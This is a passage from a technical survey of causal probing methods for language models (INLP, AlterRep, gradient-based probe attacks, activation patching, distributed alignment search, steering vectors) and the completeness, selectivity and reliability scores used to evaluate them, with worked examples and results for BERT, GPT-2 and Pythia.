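Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, turned INLP into a method for setting a property to a chosen value. AlterRep first runs INLP and keeps all its classifiers, each with weights *w* of length 1. Let *n* be what remains of *h* after INLP has deleted all their directions. The new states are

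*h*⁺ = *n* + *α* Σ |*w*·*h*| *w* and *h*⁻ = *n* − *α* Σ |*w*·*h*| *w*

where the sums run over the classifiers. Every classifier gives *h*⁺ a positive score and *h*⁻ a negative one, whatever the original state was. With *α* = 1, a state on the wrong side of a classifier's boundary moves to its mirror image on the other side. In the two-number example, this is the full flip to (−3, 1), and *α* = 0.1 gives (−0.3, 1).

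Ravfogel and colleagues used eight directions and *α* = 4. That *α* would move (3, 1) to (−12, 1) and change the noun's score to −7.78. Canby and colleagues got the best balance in BERT's last layer with *α* = 0.1. A large *α* ensures that the change affects later layers, but it also magnifies the effect of any overlap with other properties.

The 2021 experiment reduced this overlap through its choice of training data. It tested whether BERT keeps track of relative clauses, as in "The skater the officers love ___ happy". To predict "is", BERT has to treat the blank as outside the clause "the officers love". Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifiers to tell words inside such clauses from words outside them. They used only sentences with past-tense verbs, which rarely show number in English, so the classifiers were unlikely to pick up verb agreement. Moving the state at the blank to the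 "inside" value should make "are" more likely, and moving it to "outside" should make "is" more likely. BERT's predictions followed this pattern only when the researchers changed the middle layers, although all layers encoded the clause boundaries.

### Following the gradient of a probe

Deleting or mirroring directions requires a linear probe, but gradient-based edits work with any probe whose output is smooth enough, including multilayer probes. The gradient shows how a small change in each entry of the hidden state would affect the probe's output. The researcher freezes the probe and uses the gradient to change the hidden state until the probe outputs the desired value.

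Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, changed the model's internal state with ordinary gradient descent, lowering the probe's loss for the target value until it had not improved for 5,000 steps. Their probes predicted the grammatical structure of ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The verb is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if only the dog was falling. Changing the state towards either structure tests whether the model's choice of verb changes to match, without requiring an ungrammatical sentence. The results suggested that the standard BERT model uses this kind of structure to predict words, but that a version trained further to answer questions does not.

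Nothing in this procedure limits how far the state can move. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, added a limit by borrowing methods for fooling image classifiers. No entry of the state may change by more than *ε*. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

*h'* = *h* − *ε* · sign(∇ loss(*g*(*h*), *z'*))

Here *g* is the probe, *z'* is the target value and ∇ is the gradient with respect to *h*. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, −1 or 0. Davies and colleagues print a plus sign in this formula, although they describe a step that lowers the loss. The original attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses a plus sign because it raises the loss for the correct label. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) uses a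 minus sign for attacks that aim at a chosen label.

Because of the sign function, an entry that barely matters to the probe moves as far as the most important one. If the probe's weights in the two-number example are exactly (1, 0), a step with *ε* = 3.1 takes (3, 1) to (−0.1, 1) and leaves the noun plural. If training instead gave the second entry a weight of 0.01, the same step would lead to (−0.1, −2.1), and the noun's score would fall to −1.56. In BERT, a step that changes all 768 entries by *ε* moves the vector a distance of about 28*ε*.

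Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves any entry that is more than *ε* from its original value back to the nearest value within that limit. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, it can follow a curved boundary that a single step would miss. Davies and colleagues used 40 steps of size *ε*/10. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that need no tuning with two existing attacks, FAB and Square Attack (*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, 2020). One of these attacks may fail completely on some classifiers, but in the paper's tests at least one of the others always worked well.

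These methods come from research on fooling classifiers, and they can also fool a probe. In the 2014 experiments, one type of image classifier mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Altering a hidden state may likewise change the probe's prediction without changing the encoding that the model uses. If so, an unchanged output is not evidence that the model ignores the property. HDMI, a method from Khorasani and colleagues, uses no probe and instead follows the gradient of the model's own output scores.

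### Copying a state from another input

Activation patching takes the new state from another run of the model. The researcher runs "The boy with the keys ___ the door" and records the hidden state at the blank after some layer, then runs "The boys with the keys ___ the door" and replaces the state at the same place with the recorded one before the model finishes. If the verb changes from "lock" to "locks", the copied state carried enough information to determine it. Repeating this for each layer and position shows where in the network the difference between the two sentences affects the verb.

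This method needs no labels or probe, but it does need pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under study, because patching transfers everything in the state. If the second sentence were "The child near the window ___ the door", the patch would also carry over the difference in nouns and meaning. The tokens must also line up so that the copied state goes into the corresponding position.

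Testing every position in every layer takes a separate run for each combination of position and layer. Attribution patching, as Khorasani and colleagues describe it, replaces these runs with a linear estimate based on gradients, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It is faster, but the estimate can be wrong where the model responds nonlinearly to the change.

Suppose the sentence with "boy" gives the state (−2, 5). Its subject score is −2 and its noun score is (−2 + 5)/√2, or 2.12. Patching this state in place of (3, 1) makes the subject singular and keeps the noun plural, as intended. The state comes from a real sentence with a plural noun, so its second entry offsets the change in the first. But we can't tell from the patch alone which part of the state carries the subject's number.

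### Swapping only a learned part of the state

Distributed alignment search narrows the swap down to a subspace, meaning a small set of directions. Let *R* be a matrix whose *k* rows are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, *h* the state to change and *s* the state from the other input. The new state is

*h'* = *h* + *R*ᵀ*R*(*s* − *h*)

which takes the part of the state along those *k* directions from *s* and keeps the rest of *h*. At first, *R* is random. For each training pair, the researcher specifies what the model should output if the swap transfers only the chosen property. Gradient descent then adjusts *R* until the model's output agrees, while the model's own weights stay fixed. Canby and colleagues note that methods of this kind train on matched pairs, which probe-based interventions don't require.

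In the example, swapping only the first entry would give (−2, 1), and the noun's score would fall to −0.71. The direction (1, −1)/√2 is a better choice because it is at right angles to the one that encodes the noun's number. Swapping along it gives (−1.5, 5.5), which changes the subject's score to −1.5 and leaves the noun's score at 2.83. A search could find this direction only if some of the training outputs depend on the nearest noun. If the researcher trains only on verbs, a subspace that changes both properties could fit just as well.

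The training signal also makes the result harder to interpret. Because the search looks for directions that produce the desired output when swapped, a powerful enough search may find some that play little part in the model's normal computation. Testing the learned subspace on new words and sentence types partly guards against this, because a swap that merely exploits the training pairs is less likely to work there.

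### Adding a difference of averages

A steering vector is a fixed vector that the researcher adds to many different states. The simplest kind is a difference in means, such as the average state for singular subjects minus the average for plural ones. Adding the vector *v* changes a state *h* to *h'* = *h* + *cv*, where *c* sets the strength. Computing *v* this way requires two labelled groups of inputs, but they need not be matched pairs.

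Pairs still help when the subject and the nearby noun usually agree. If each of the four states from the earlier example occurs equally often, *v* is (−4, 0). If the subject and noun agree in 80 of 100 sentences, as in the earlier table of counts, *v* becomes (−2.8, −1.2), because the singular group contains more singular nouns. Adding this vector to (3, 1) gives (0.2, −0.2), which leaves the subject slightly plural and reduces the noun's score to zero. Comparing only sentences with the same nearby noun gives (−4, 0) again, however often each combination occurs.

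A steering vector moves every state by the same amount, unlike AlterRep. Adding (−4, 0) takes (3, 1) to (−1, 1), where the subject is singular, but it takes (6, 1) only to (2, 1), where the subject is still plural. A large enough *c* would flip both states but push the first much further than necessary.

Researchers can also remove the property by subtracting the part of each state that lies along the same direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this is a special case of LEACE, for states with zero mean and uncorrelated entries of equal variance. Hidden states don't usually meet these conditions, and LEACE corrects for that. *MidSteer* also defines a flip that reverses the covariance between the states and the property. For a property with two values, the smallest such edit subtracts twice what LEACE subtracts.

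### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on the question and then on the available data.

| Method | Question | Matched pairs? | Strength setting | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Does the output depend on linearly readable information? | No | Number of directions | Deletes too much and leaves nonlinear traces |
| RLACE | Same as INLP | No | Number of directions, fixed in advance | Leaves nonlinear traces |
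| LEACE | Same as INLP | No | None | Leaves nonlinear traces |
| AlterRep | Does the output change if the property takes the other value? | No | *α* | Also flips properties with overlapping directions |
| FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | Same as AlterRep, including nonlinear encodings | No | *ε* | Fools the probe or damages other properties |
| Activation patching | Where does a difference between two inputs affect the output? | Yes | None | Transfers every difference between the inputs |
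| Distributed alignment search | Which part of the state carries the property? | Yes | Number of directions | Finds directions the model doesn't normally use |
| Steering vector | Does a fixed push change the output in the expected way? | Helpful | *c* | Overshoots or carries along correlated properties |

The results of removing a property are hard to interpret, although removal seems the most direct test of whether a model needs that property. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so a state with the number removed may be unlike anything the later layers have processed. A wrong verb could then result from the unusual state rather than from the missing number. Setting the number to singular avoids part of this problem, because "The boys" has a natural counterpart in "The boy". The objection is weaker for a property that a sentence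 can lack, such as the presence of a date.

Patching is a good starting point if matched pairs are easy to write, because the copied state is one the model produces. The probe-based methods are useful when such pairs are hard to find, or when the researcher wants a combination of properties that no available sentence has. If it is unclear whether the encoding is linear, Davies and colleagues suggest running gradient-based interventions against both a linear and a multilayer probe and comparing their effects on the output.

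Most of these methods also require choosing a strength for the change. The effect on the output is a poor guide to this choice, because a large enough change in almost any direction will alter the verb. Davies and colleagues chose *ε* = 0.1 after finding that even random changes of size 0.3 did considerable damage. Canby and colleagues tried 29 values of *ε* from 0.005 to 5 and judged each by applying separate validation probes to the changed state.

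## Checking that the intervention did what was intended

Canby and colleagues examine the hidden state directly, because the verb alone can't show whether an intervention changed the subject's number and nothing else. They run validation probes that played no part in the intervention on the state before and after the change, and use the probes' outputs to compute two scores between 0 and 1. Completeness measures how fully the target property changed, and selectivity measures how little the other properties changed.

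### Completeness

A validation probe *v* takes a hidden state *h* and returns a probability for each value of a property *Z*, written P*ᵥ*(*Z* | *h*). Canby and colleagues interpret each probability as a measure of how strongly *h* encodes that value. When *Z* is grammatical number, the probe should give plural a probability of 1 if *h* encodes "plural" with certainty, and give singular and plural 0.5 each if *h* encodes nothing about number.

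To score an intervention, they measure how far the probe's output is from the output that a perfect intervention would produce. Their measure is the total variation distance,

*δ*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*z*) − *Q*(*z*)|

where the sum runs over the values of the property. With two values, this is simply the difference in the probability of either one, so 0.9/0.1 and 0.6/0.4 are 0.3 apart. Any distance between 0 and 1 would do, but this one puts flips and removals on the same scale.

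For a flip, the completeness of one changed state is

*c* = 1 − *δ*(*P̂*, *P\**)

where *P̂* is the probe's output for the changed state and *P\** gives the new value a probability of 1. Suppose the intervention should make "boy" plural. If the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.90, the distance is 0.10 and completeness is 0.90. For a property with more than two values, the researcher flips the state to each of the other values in turn and averages the scores. If a past-tense sentence scores 0.9 for the flip to present and 0.6 for the flip to future, its completeness is 0.75.

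For a removal, *P\** gives all *k* values the same probability, and the formula becomes

*c* = 1 − [*k*/(*k* − 1)] · *δ*(*P̂*, *P\**)

The extra factor is needed because no distribution can be further than 1 − 1/*k* from the uniform one. With two values, the greatest distance is 0.5, so the factor is 2. If a removal leaves the probe at 0.8/0.2, the distance from 0.5/0.5 is 0.3 and the completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.40. Without the factor, a removal that changed nothing would score at least 0.5.

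Neither formula includes the probe's output before the intervention. If the probe gives an unaltered state probabilities of 0.6 for singular and 0.4 for plural, an intervention that changes nothing scores 0.4 as a flip and 0.8 as a removal. Completeness is therefore only informative if the probe is confident about unaltered states, which a researcher can check by computing completeness for those states.

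### Selectivity and reliability

Selectivity compares the probe's output for some other property *Z*ⱼ before and after the intervention:

*s* = 1 − *δ*(*P̂*ⱼ, *P*ⱼ)/*m*, with *m* = max(1 − min *P*ⱼ, max *P*ⱼ)

Here *P*ⱼ is the probe's output for the original state and *P̂*ⱼ is its output for the changed one. The score does not depend on the right answer, because a selective intervention should leave the probe's output unchanged even where it was wrong. Dividing by *m*, the furthest the output could have moved, puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1. The output would move that far if all the probability went to the value that was least likely before. The second term in the formula for *m* is never larger than the first, so *m* is 1 minus the smallest original probability.

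Suppose the probe for the nearby noun gives 0.7 for plural and 0.3 for singular, and after the intervention it gives 0.5 for each. The distance is 0.2 and *m* is 0.7, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7, or about 0.71. If the researcher tracks several other properties, selectivity is the average over them. This average can hide serious damage, because an intervention that completely reverses one property and leaves nine others unchanged still scores 0.9, so it helps to report each property separately.

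The scores for a whole test set, *C* and *S*, are averages over its hidden states. Canby and colleagues combine them into reliability, the harmonic mean:

*R* = 2*CS*/(*C* + *S*)

Completeness of 0.90 and selectivity of 0.71 give a reliability (their harmonic mean) of about 0.80, close to their ordinary mean. The two means differ much more when one score is very low. For example, an intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and, with a confident probe, almost no completeness. Its ordinary mean would be about 0.5, but its harmonic mean is close to 0.

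With these scores, the researcher can say more about what a change in the output means, or the lack of one.

| Completeness | Selectivity | Output | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Changes | Evidence that the model uses the property |
| High | High | Stays the same | Evidence that later layers ignore this encoding or rebuild the original one |
| High | Low | Changes | Another property may be responsible |
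| Low | High or low | Stays the same | Very little, because the property may not have changed |

The researcher chooses the intervention strength with the highest reliability before looking at the verb. Reliability weights completeness and selectivity equally, but someone worried mainly about false positives could reasonably accept lower completeness for higher selectivity.

### Results for BERT

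Canby and colleagues applied six intervention methods to the subject's grammatical number at the blank. Their test set contained about 305,000 Wikipedia sentences, but only the roughly 50,000 with a noun like "keys" before the blank allow a test of selectivity. The table gives the scores in BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

| Method | Type | Strength | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
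|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear flip | *α* = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient-based flip | *ε* = 0.112 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient-based flip | *ε* = 0.112 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient-based flip | *ε* = 0.112 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 8 directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 33 directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

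The standard errors are all below 0.002, so the choice of test sentences doesn't explain the differences. These errors don't include variation from retraining the probes.

The gradient-based methods and the removal methods have similar reliability for opposite reasons. FGSM changes the subject's grammatical number but badly disturbs information about the nearby noun. INLP mostly preserves that information, but its completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of the two values for the subject's number a probability of about 0.83 on average. Making an intervention stronger generally raised completeness and lowered selectivity, and only AlterRep reached high values of both.

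At the same *ε*, PGD was less complete than FGSM on the separate validation probe. This is a little surprising, because PGD's many small steps should make it better at changing the output of the probe it follows. The steps may fit more closely to quirks of the intervention probe that don't carry over to another probe.

### Other models give a different ranking

By the time the paper appeared in conference proceedings in December 2025, Canby and colleagues had extended the experiment to four left-to-right models: GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available models. The numbers in the Pythia names are parameter counts in millions (M) or billions (B). The table gives each method's best reliability in the final layer. The researchers ran only three of the methods on the two larger Pythia models because they lacked the computing power to run the rest.

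| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

In all five models except BERT, the gradient-based methods score above 0.9 and beat every linear method. The validation probes in Pythia-160M's final layer were 97.3% accurate for the subject's number and 94.4% for the nearby noun's. The noun probe is clearly more accurate than BERT's, so there is more reason to trust Pythia-160M's selectivity scores.

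The ranking also depends on the layer. In BERT, the gradient-based methods are more reliable than AlterRep up to layer 9, but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. In the other models, they are more reliable in every layer. This explains why versions of the paper describe the result differently. In an earlier version, which covered only BERT, Canby and colleagues concluded that nonlinear interventions work better in early and middle layers and linear ones in later layers. In the published abstract, they call nonlinear interventions "almost always more reliable". The five-model results support the newer wording, except in BERT's last three layers.

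Linear methods could plausibly do better near the end of a network, because the model computes its logits from the final hidden state with a linear formula, so information that decides between two verbs has to be linearly separable there. Earlier states still pass through nonlinear layers, so the information in them need not be linearly separable. BERT fits this explanation, and so does Pythia-160M, where linear methods are more reliable in the first and last layers than in between. GPT-2 doesn't fit, because INLP and AlterRep become much less reliable in its final layer. Canby and colleagues don't claim to have settled whether models store properties linearly, but they warn that evidence of linear storage in the final layer may not apply to the middle layers, which seems right.

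For someone planning an experiment, the spread within each row matters more than the ranking. INLP's reliability ranges from 0.106 in GPT-2 to 0.841 in Pythia-1.4B on the same task and the same two properties. A good score in one model is therefore weak evidence about another, so researchers should measure reliability again for each model and layer they study.

### Effect on the choice of verb

If the scores measure something real, interventions with better scores should have clearer effects on the model's behaviour. Canby and colleagues tested this by passing the altered final-layer states to the part of BERT that predicts the word, and counting how often BERT still preferred the correct verb form. BERT almost always prefers the correct form without an intervention.

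Sufficiently strong flips reduced this accuracy almost to zero. Random damage couldn't have done that, because the test compares only two verb forms, and a model that had lost all information about number would still pick the right one about half the time. Near-zero accuracy means that BERT consistently chose the form that matched the new number. The removals were less complete and had less effect. GPT-2 and Pythia-160M showed the same general pattern, and Canby and colleagues take this as a sign that their measures work.

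However, the comparison between flips and removals isn't quite fair, because even a perfect removal should lower accuracy less than a perfect flip. About 70% of the test sentences have a singular subject, so a model with no information about the subject would still be right about 70% of the time if it always preferred singular verbs. Some of the difference in effect therefore comes from the different aims of the two interventions rather than from how well they work.

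Intervening on the final layer also makes a large effect likely. The state at the blank is the last thing BERT computes before it scores the possible words, so it must already encode which verb form to prefer. Since the correct form always matches the subject, a probe trained on the subject's number can succeed by reading the verb's number instead. An intervention based on that probe would then change the verb without showing how BERT determines which form to use. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that the results might have been different in earlier layers, and add that they were studying the interventions, not how models handle agreement.

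In Pythia-160M, the gradient-based methods affected the verb most at strengths above their most reliable setting. At those strengths, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was considerably lower. Choosing *ε* for the largest effect on the verb would therefore have produced a less precise intervention.

### The dispute over removal

Kumar and colleagues argued that removal methods damage properties correlated with the target, and others found that the removed information was often recoverable. Some of this work questioned causal probing as a whole. Canby and colleagues reply that the earlier studies tested whether a model could learn to use the property again with further training, whereas causal probing tests what an existing model uses, with its weights fixed. They add that those studies tested only linear removal, so the results do not show that flips have the same problems.

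An early workshop version of the paper, *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, described removals as far less complete than flips "across the board" and suggested that removal may not be an effective approach to causal probing. A later version, still based only on BERT, found flips more complete and more reliable in every layer, but the published abstract makes no such claim.

The results from five models do not justify rejecting removal in general. INLP is more reliable than AlterRep in all three Pythia models, and RLACE is more reliable than AlterRep in GPT-2. INLP's reliability of 0.841 in Pythia-1.4B implies a completeness of at least 0.73, more than twice its completeness in BERT, because reliability is a harmonic mean and can't be that high if either score is lower. Still, the best method in every model was a flip, so there is little reason to choose removal when the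 property has an opposite value to flip to.

Removal scores also depend on treating 0.5/0.5 as the ideal output, which is debatable. In other uses of removal, such as hiding a person's gender from a classifier, researchers train a new probe on the altered states. If those states contain no information about the property, the new probe learns to output how common each value is. For subject number, that would be about 0.7/0.3, which gives a completeness of only 0.60 under the formula. Canby and colleagues argue that this standard doesn't apply to causal probing, because neither the model nor the validation probe has trained on altered states. Neither has had a chance to learn to fall back on the most common value.

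The argument explains why the ideal output need not be 0.7/0.3, but it doesn't show that a fixed probe will output 0.5/0.5 when the information is gone. The validation probe was trained on data with the same majority of singular subjects, so it may assign singular a higher probability when its input contains no evidence of number. No one can test this on real examples, because every English subject is singular or plural.

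Suppose that, after a removal, the probe gives every state a 0.9 probability of being singular. Its output then reveals nothing about the subject's original number, yet completeness is only 0.20. Canby and colleagues could fairly defend the low score by pointing out that the later layers are fixed too. If those layers respond to the state as the probe does, the intervention has made every subject singular instead of removing number. But completeness would also be 0.20 if the probe still classified singular and plural subjects correctly with 90% confidence. To tell these cases apart, the researcher should also check whether the probe's outputs still differ between sentences with singular and plural subjects.

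### What the validation probes can miss

Validation probes are trained on states that the model produced from real sentences. An intervention may produce a state unlike any of them, and a probe that is accurate on ordinary states may be wrong about that one. The problem is most serious for gradient-based methods, because they can fool a probe. Changes that fool one image classifier often fool others trained on different data. The same could happen with two probes trained on the same kind of hidden states, even if the states came from separate sentences.

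Canby and colleagues repeated the evaluation of BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes, in case multilayer ones favoured the gradient-based methods, which also rely on multilayer probes. The ranking of methods hardly changed. In BERT, INLP and RLACE scored higher on completeness and lower on selectivity than they had with multilayer probes. AlterRep also became less selective, so its lead in the last layers shrank. One would expect this, since a linear probe detects only the kind of information that linear methods change, while a multilayer probe can also use the nonlinear traces they leave behind.

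This check addresses possible bias towards one kind of probe, but the linear probes were not trained on altered states either. The verb results are better evidence that the gradient-based changes did more than change the probes' outputs, because otherwise BERT would not have started to rank the wrong verb above the correct one. That evidence covers only the final layer. For interventions in earlier layers, a researcher could also apply probes after each later layer to see whether the new value persists.

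Selectivity has a different weakness, because a poor probe can inflate it. A probe that always produces the same output would give every intervention a perfect selectivity of 1. BERT's noun probe does only slightly better than a constant answer, so the selectivity scores for BERT may be too high. A researcher should report the probe's accuracy together with them.

The experiment also tracks only one property besides the target. An intervention could erase the verb's tense or meaning and still get a selectivity of 1. The test of verb choice wouldn't reveal this either, because it compares only two forms of the same verb. BERT could assign very low probabilities to both "lock" and "locks", and the result would still depend only on which one was higher.

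Testing five models gives better evidence than testing BERT alone, but all five do the same task, and both properties have only two values. Canby and colleagues say they chose a simple task to avoid unknown influences and to compare models that can all solve it almost perfectly. They leave harder tasks to future work, though their formulas allow for more properties and more values. That is a sensible way to introduce a measure, but it leaves open how well the methods would do on a property such as the word that ends a line of verse, which can take thousands of values. Computing completeness in full would then mean changing each state to every one of those values.

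### Judging an intervention by the output

Two benchmarks avoid validation probes by testing an intervention's effect on the model's output. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can separate the attributes of an entity inside a model. For example, a model may encode both the country and the continent of Paris. A researcher could replace the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold the country with the same part from a run about Tokyo. The model should then place Paris in Japan, which corresponds to completeness, but still in Europe, which corresponds to selectivity.

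Huang, Wu and colleagues compared methods from five families on Llama 2 7B. Distributed alignment search learns which directions to swap, and a version trained on several tasks at once performed best. Training on several tasks also improved differential binary masking, which learns which entries of the state to swap. These results fit the earlier example with two numbers, where the search could find a direction that leaves the nearby noun unaffected only if its training included outputs that depend on that noun. *RAVEL* also found that some attributes are harder to separate than others, and that separate representations emerge gradually across the layers.

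*CausalGym* (2024), by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, measures how strongly each method can influence a range of grammatical behaviours. Distributed alignment search did very well here too. It can find directions that the model doesn't normally use, so the benchmark includes control tasks, adapted from those used for ordinary probes, to make the comparison between methods fairer. A method that succeeds just as well on an arbitrary task as on a grammatical one has probably not found anything about grammar.

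Arora, Jurafsky and Potts also followed two of these behaviours through a model's training to see how the causal effects developed. One concerns words such as "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. The other is the link between a question word and the gap it fills, such as "what" and the missing object of "locked" in "what the boy locked". Khorasani and colleagues later used sentences from *CausalGym* but scored their interventions by completeness and selectivity.

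Judging an intervention by the model's output avoids relying on a probe to interpret an unfamiliar state. It instead shows how the model uses that state, which is what causal probing is meant to reveal. But the researcher must already know which outputs depend on each property.

The two approaches differ most when the output does not change. If the model still places Paris in France after the swap, the swap may have missed the encoding of the country, or the model may be getting the answer from another position or layer. A validation probe can help decide between these explanations. If it predicts "Japan" from the altered state with high confidence, a failed swap is less likely, and the next step is to find out why the model's answer didn't change.

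## Why a readable direction may not change the output

A validation probe may classify an altered state as plural with high confidence while the model still gives "locks" a higher probability than "lock". Later layers may have restored the singular, or they may get the subject's number from another position. The altered direction may also have little influence on the output in this sentence, or it may influence words other than the two verbs. If the verb does change, the intervention may have changed it by a route that the model doesn't use on ordinary text.

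### Measuring the effect on behaviour

Researchers measure changes in behaviour in several ways, which can give conflicting results. For example, a model might give "locks" a probability of 0.30, "lock" 0.05 and all other words together 0.65. One intervention lowers the logit of "locks" by 0.5 and raises the logit of "lock" by 1. Another lowers both logits by 4.

| | P("locks") | P("lock") | Logit difference | KL divergence | Right verb ahead? |
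|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.79 | 0 | Yes |
| Push towards "lock" | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Suppress both verbs | 0.008 | 0.001 | 1.79 | 0.98 | Yes |

The KL divergence compares the whole distribution *P* before the intervention with the distribution *Q* after it. It is the sum of *P*(*t*) log[*P*(*t*)/*Q*(*t*)] over all tokens *t*, and it is zero if the distribution doesn't change.

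Task accuracy doesn't detect either intervention, because "locks" remains more likely than "lock" after both. The logit difference detects the first but not the second, which nearly stops the model from writing either verb. The KL divergence detects the second, but it doesn't show which words became more or less likely. A researcher who reports only one of these measures can easily overlook a real effect or a damaged state.

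A fall of 1.5 in the logit difference is also hard to interpret without a scale. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) divides such changes by the total effect, which is the change from replacing the whole input. If "The boys with the keys" lowers the logit difference from 1.79 to −2.21, the total effect is −4, and the push towards "lock" produces about 38% of it.

Researchers also need a random control, as in amnesic probing. If they add a vector along the probe's direction, the control is a vector of the same length in a random direction, added at the same layer and position. If the random vector changes the verb as often as the probe's direction does, the change is not evidence about grammatical number.

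### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of an intervention into three factors. They add a vector *v* to the hidden state and measure the change in the total probability of all tokens that express a concept. To first order, which means for small steps, this change is

σ(*Jv*) × σ(*r*) × corr(*r*, *Jv*)

Here *r* is a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The matrix *J* converts a small change in the hidden state into changes in the logits, so *Jv* lists how far each token's logit moves. In the standard deviations σ and the correlation, each token is weighted by its current probability.

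The first factor is capacity, which measures how much the step changes the output. The second is responsiveness, which depends on how much probability the concept's tokens already have. The third is alignment, which measures whether the step favours those tokens over others.

The formula follows from the softmax function. If each token's logit changes by a small amount *u*ᵢ, its probability changes by about *p*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*), where *ū* is the probability-weighted average of the *u*ᵢ. Summing these changes over the concept's tokens gives the covariance of *r* and *u*, which is the product of their standard deviations and their correlation.

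When only one token's logit rises by 1, the formula reduces to *p*(1 − *p*). To first order, a token at probability 0.3 gains 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while one at 0.001 gains only about 0.001. The exact gains are 0.24 and 0.0017. The rare token's logit would have to rise by about 6.1 for its probability to reach 0.3. Yet each token's log odds rise by exactly 1, so an intervention that barely changes a token's probability can be as strong, measured in log odds, as one that changes it a lot. The logit difference between the two verbs avoids this problem.

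Responsiveness is √0.21, or 0.46, for the common token and 0.03 for the rare one. Capacity has the same two values because the push changes no other logit. A direction's capacity therefore also depends on the sentence.

Alignment can be negative even when the correct token's logit goes up. Suppose "lock" has probability 0.3 and "locks" has 0.5. A step that raises the logit of "lock" by 1 and that of "locks" by 2 raises the probability-weighted average logit by 1.3. The probability of "lock" then changes by about 0.3 × (1 − 1.3) = −0.09, and the correlation is −0.25.

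### Testing the three factors

Shafran and Geva studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B at five depths. They chose 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, and had another language model complete 304 sentence openings with and without each concept. From these texts they computed two directions per concept and layer, one from a difference in means and one from a linear probe. They counted a token as expressing the concept if it occurred in the training completions with the concept and never in the neutral ones. This rule is easy to automate, but it must also let in some unrelated words.

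Capacity predicts the size of the overall change. Half the squared capacity times the squared step length approximates the KL divergence, and this estimate closely matched the measured divergence for 64 random directions. Capacity is also concentrated in few directions. To count them, Shafran and Geva used a measure that would equal 25 if 25 directions mattered equally and the others not at all. Its median ranged from 23 to 47 across the four models, roughly 1% of the hidden state's dimensions.

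Probes don't reliably find these directions. Probe directions had only 37.6% more capacity than random directions, while difference-in-means directions had 90.4% more. Random directions are easy to beat, because on average a random direction puts only about 1% of its squared length into any fixed 1% of the dimensions. A stricter control would draw the random direction from the high-capacity part of the space.

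To test responsiveness, Shafran and Geva measured which tokens gained probability after the intervention. As long as the text stayed fluent, the tokens ranked in the top 2.5% by probability beforehand received about 94.5% of the increase. Random directions gave the same pattern, which suggests that the context limits which tokens can gain probability. But 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens, which probably already held most of the probability. Restricting the test to fluent text also favours this result, because unlikely words tend to make text less fluent.

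Alignment varies a great deal between contexts. For each context, the team computed the direction that best promotes a concept. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were almost at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed below 0.2 in most models even in later layers. A direction taken from another context kept at most 40% of the local direction's alignment.

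Shafran and Geva illustrate the conflict between capacity and alignment with the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They pushed the model towards "green" at different positions. The final position had the highest capacity, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". The push at "green", seven positions earlier, therefore had a 3.2 times larger first-order effect on the final prediction.

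The main experiment used 16,000 passages of web text. The researchers classed each of three factors (capacity, responsiveness and alignment) as high in the top quarter of cases and low in the bottom quarter, then compared the eight combinations. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the measured effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the model less likely to express the concept. When all three factors were low, the effect was practically zero.

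This result follows partly from the mathematics, because a product is small when one of its factors is small. A correlation in the bottom quarter may well be negative, which would explain the reversal. The experiment's main contribution is showing that interventions of realistic size still follow the first-order formula and that all eight combinations occur in ordinary text. Exactly one factor was low in 26 to 31% of the cases the researchers compared, so a single weak factor is a common reason for a weak effect.

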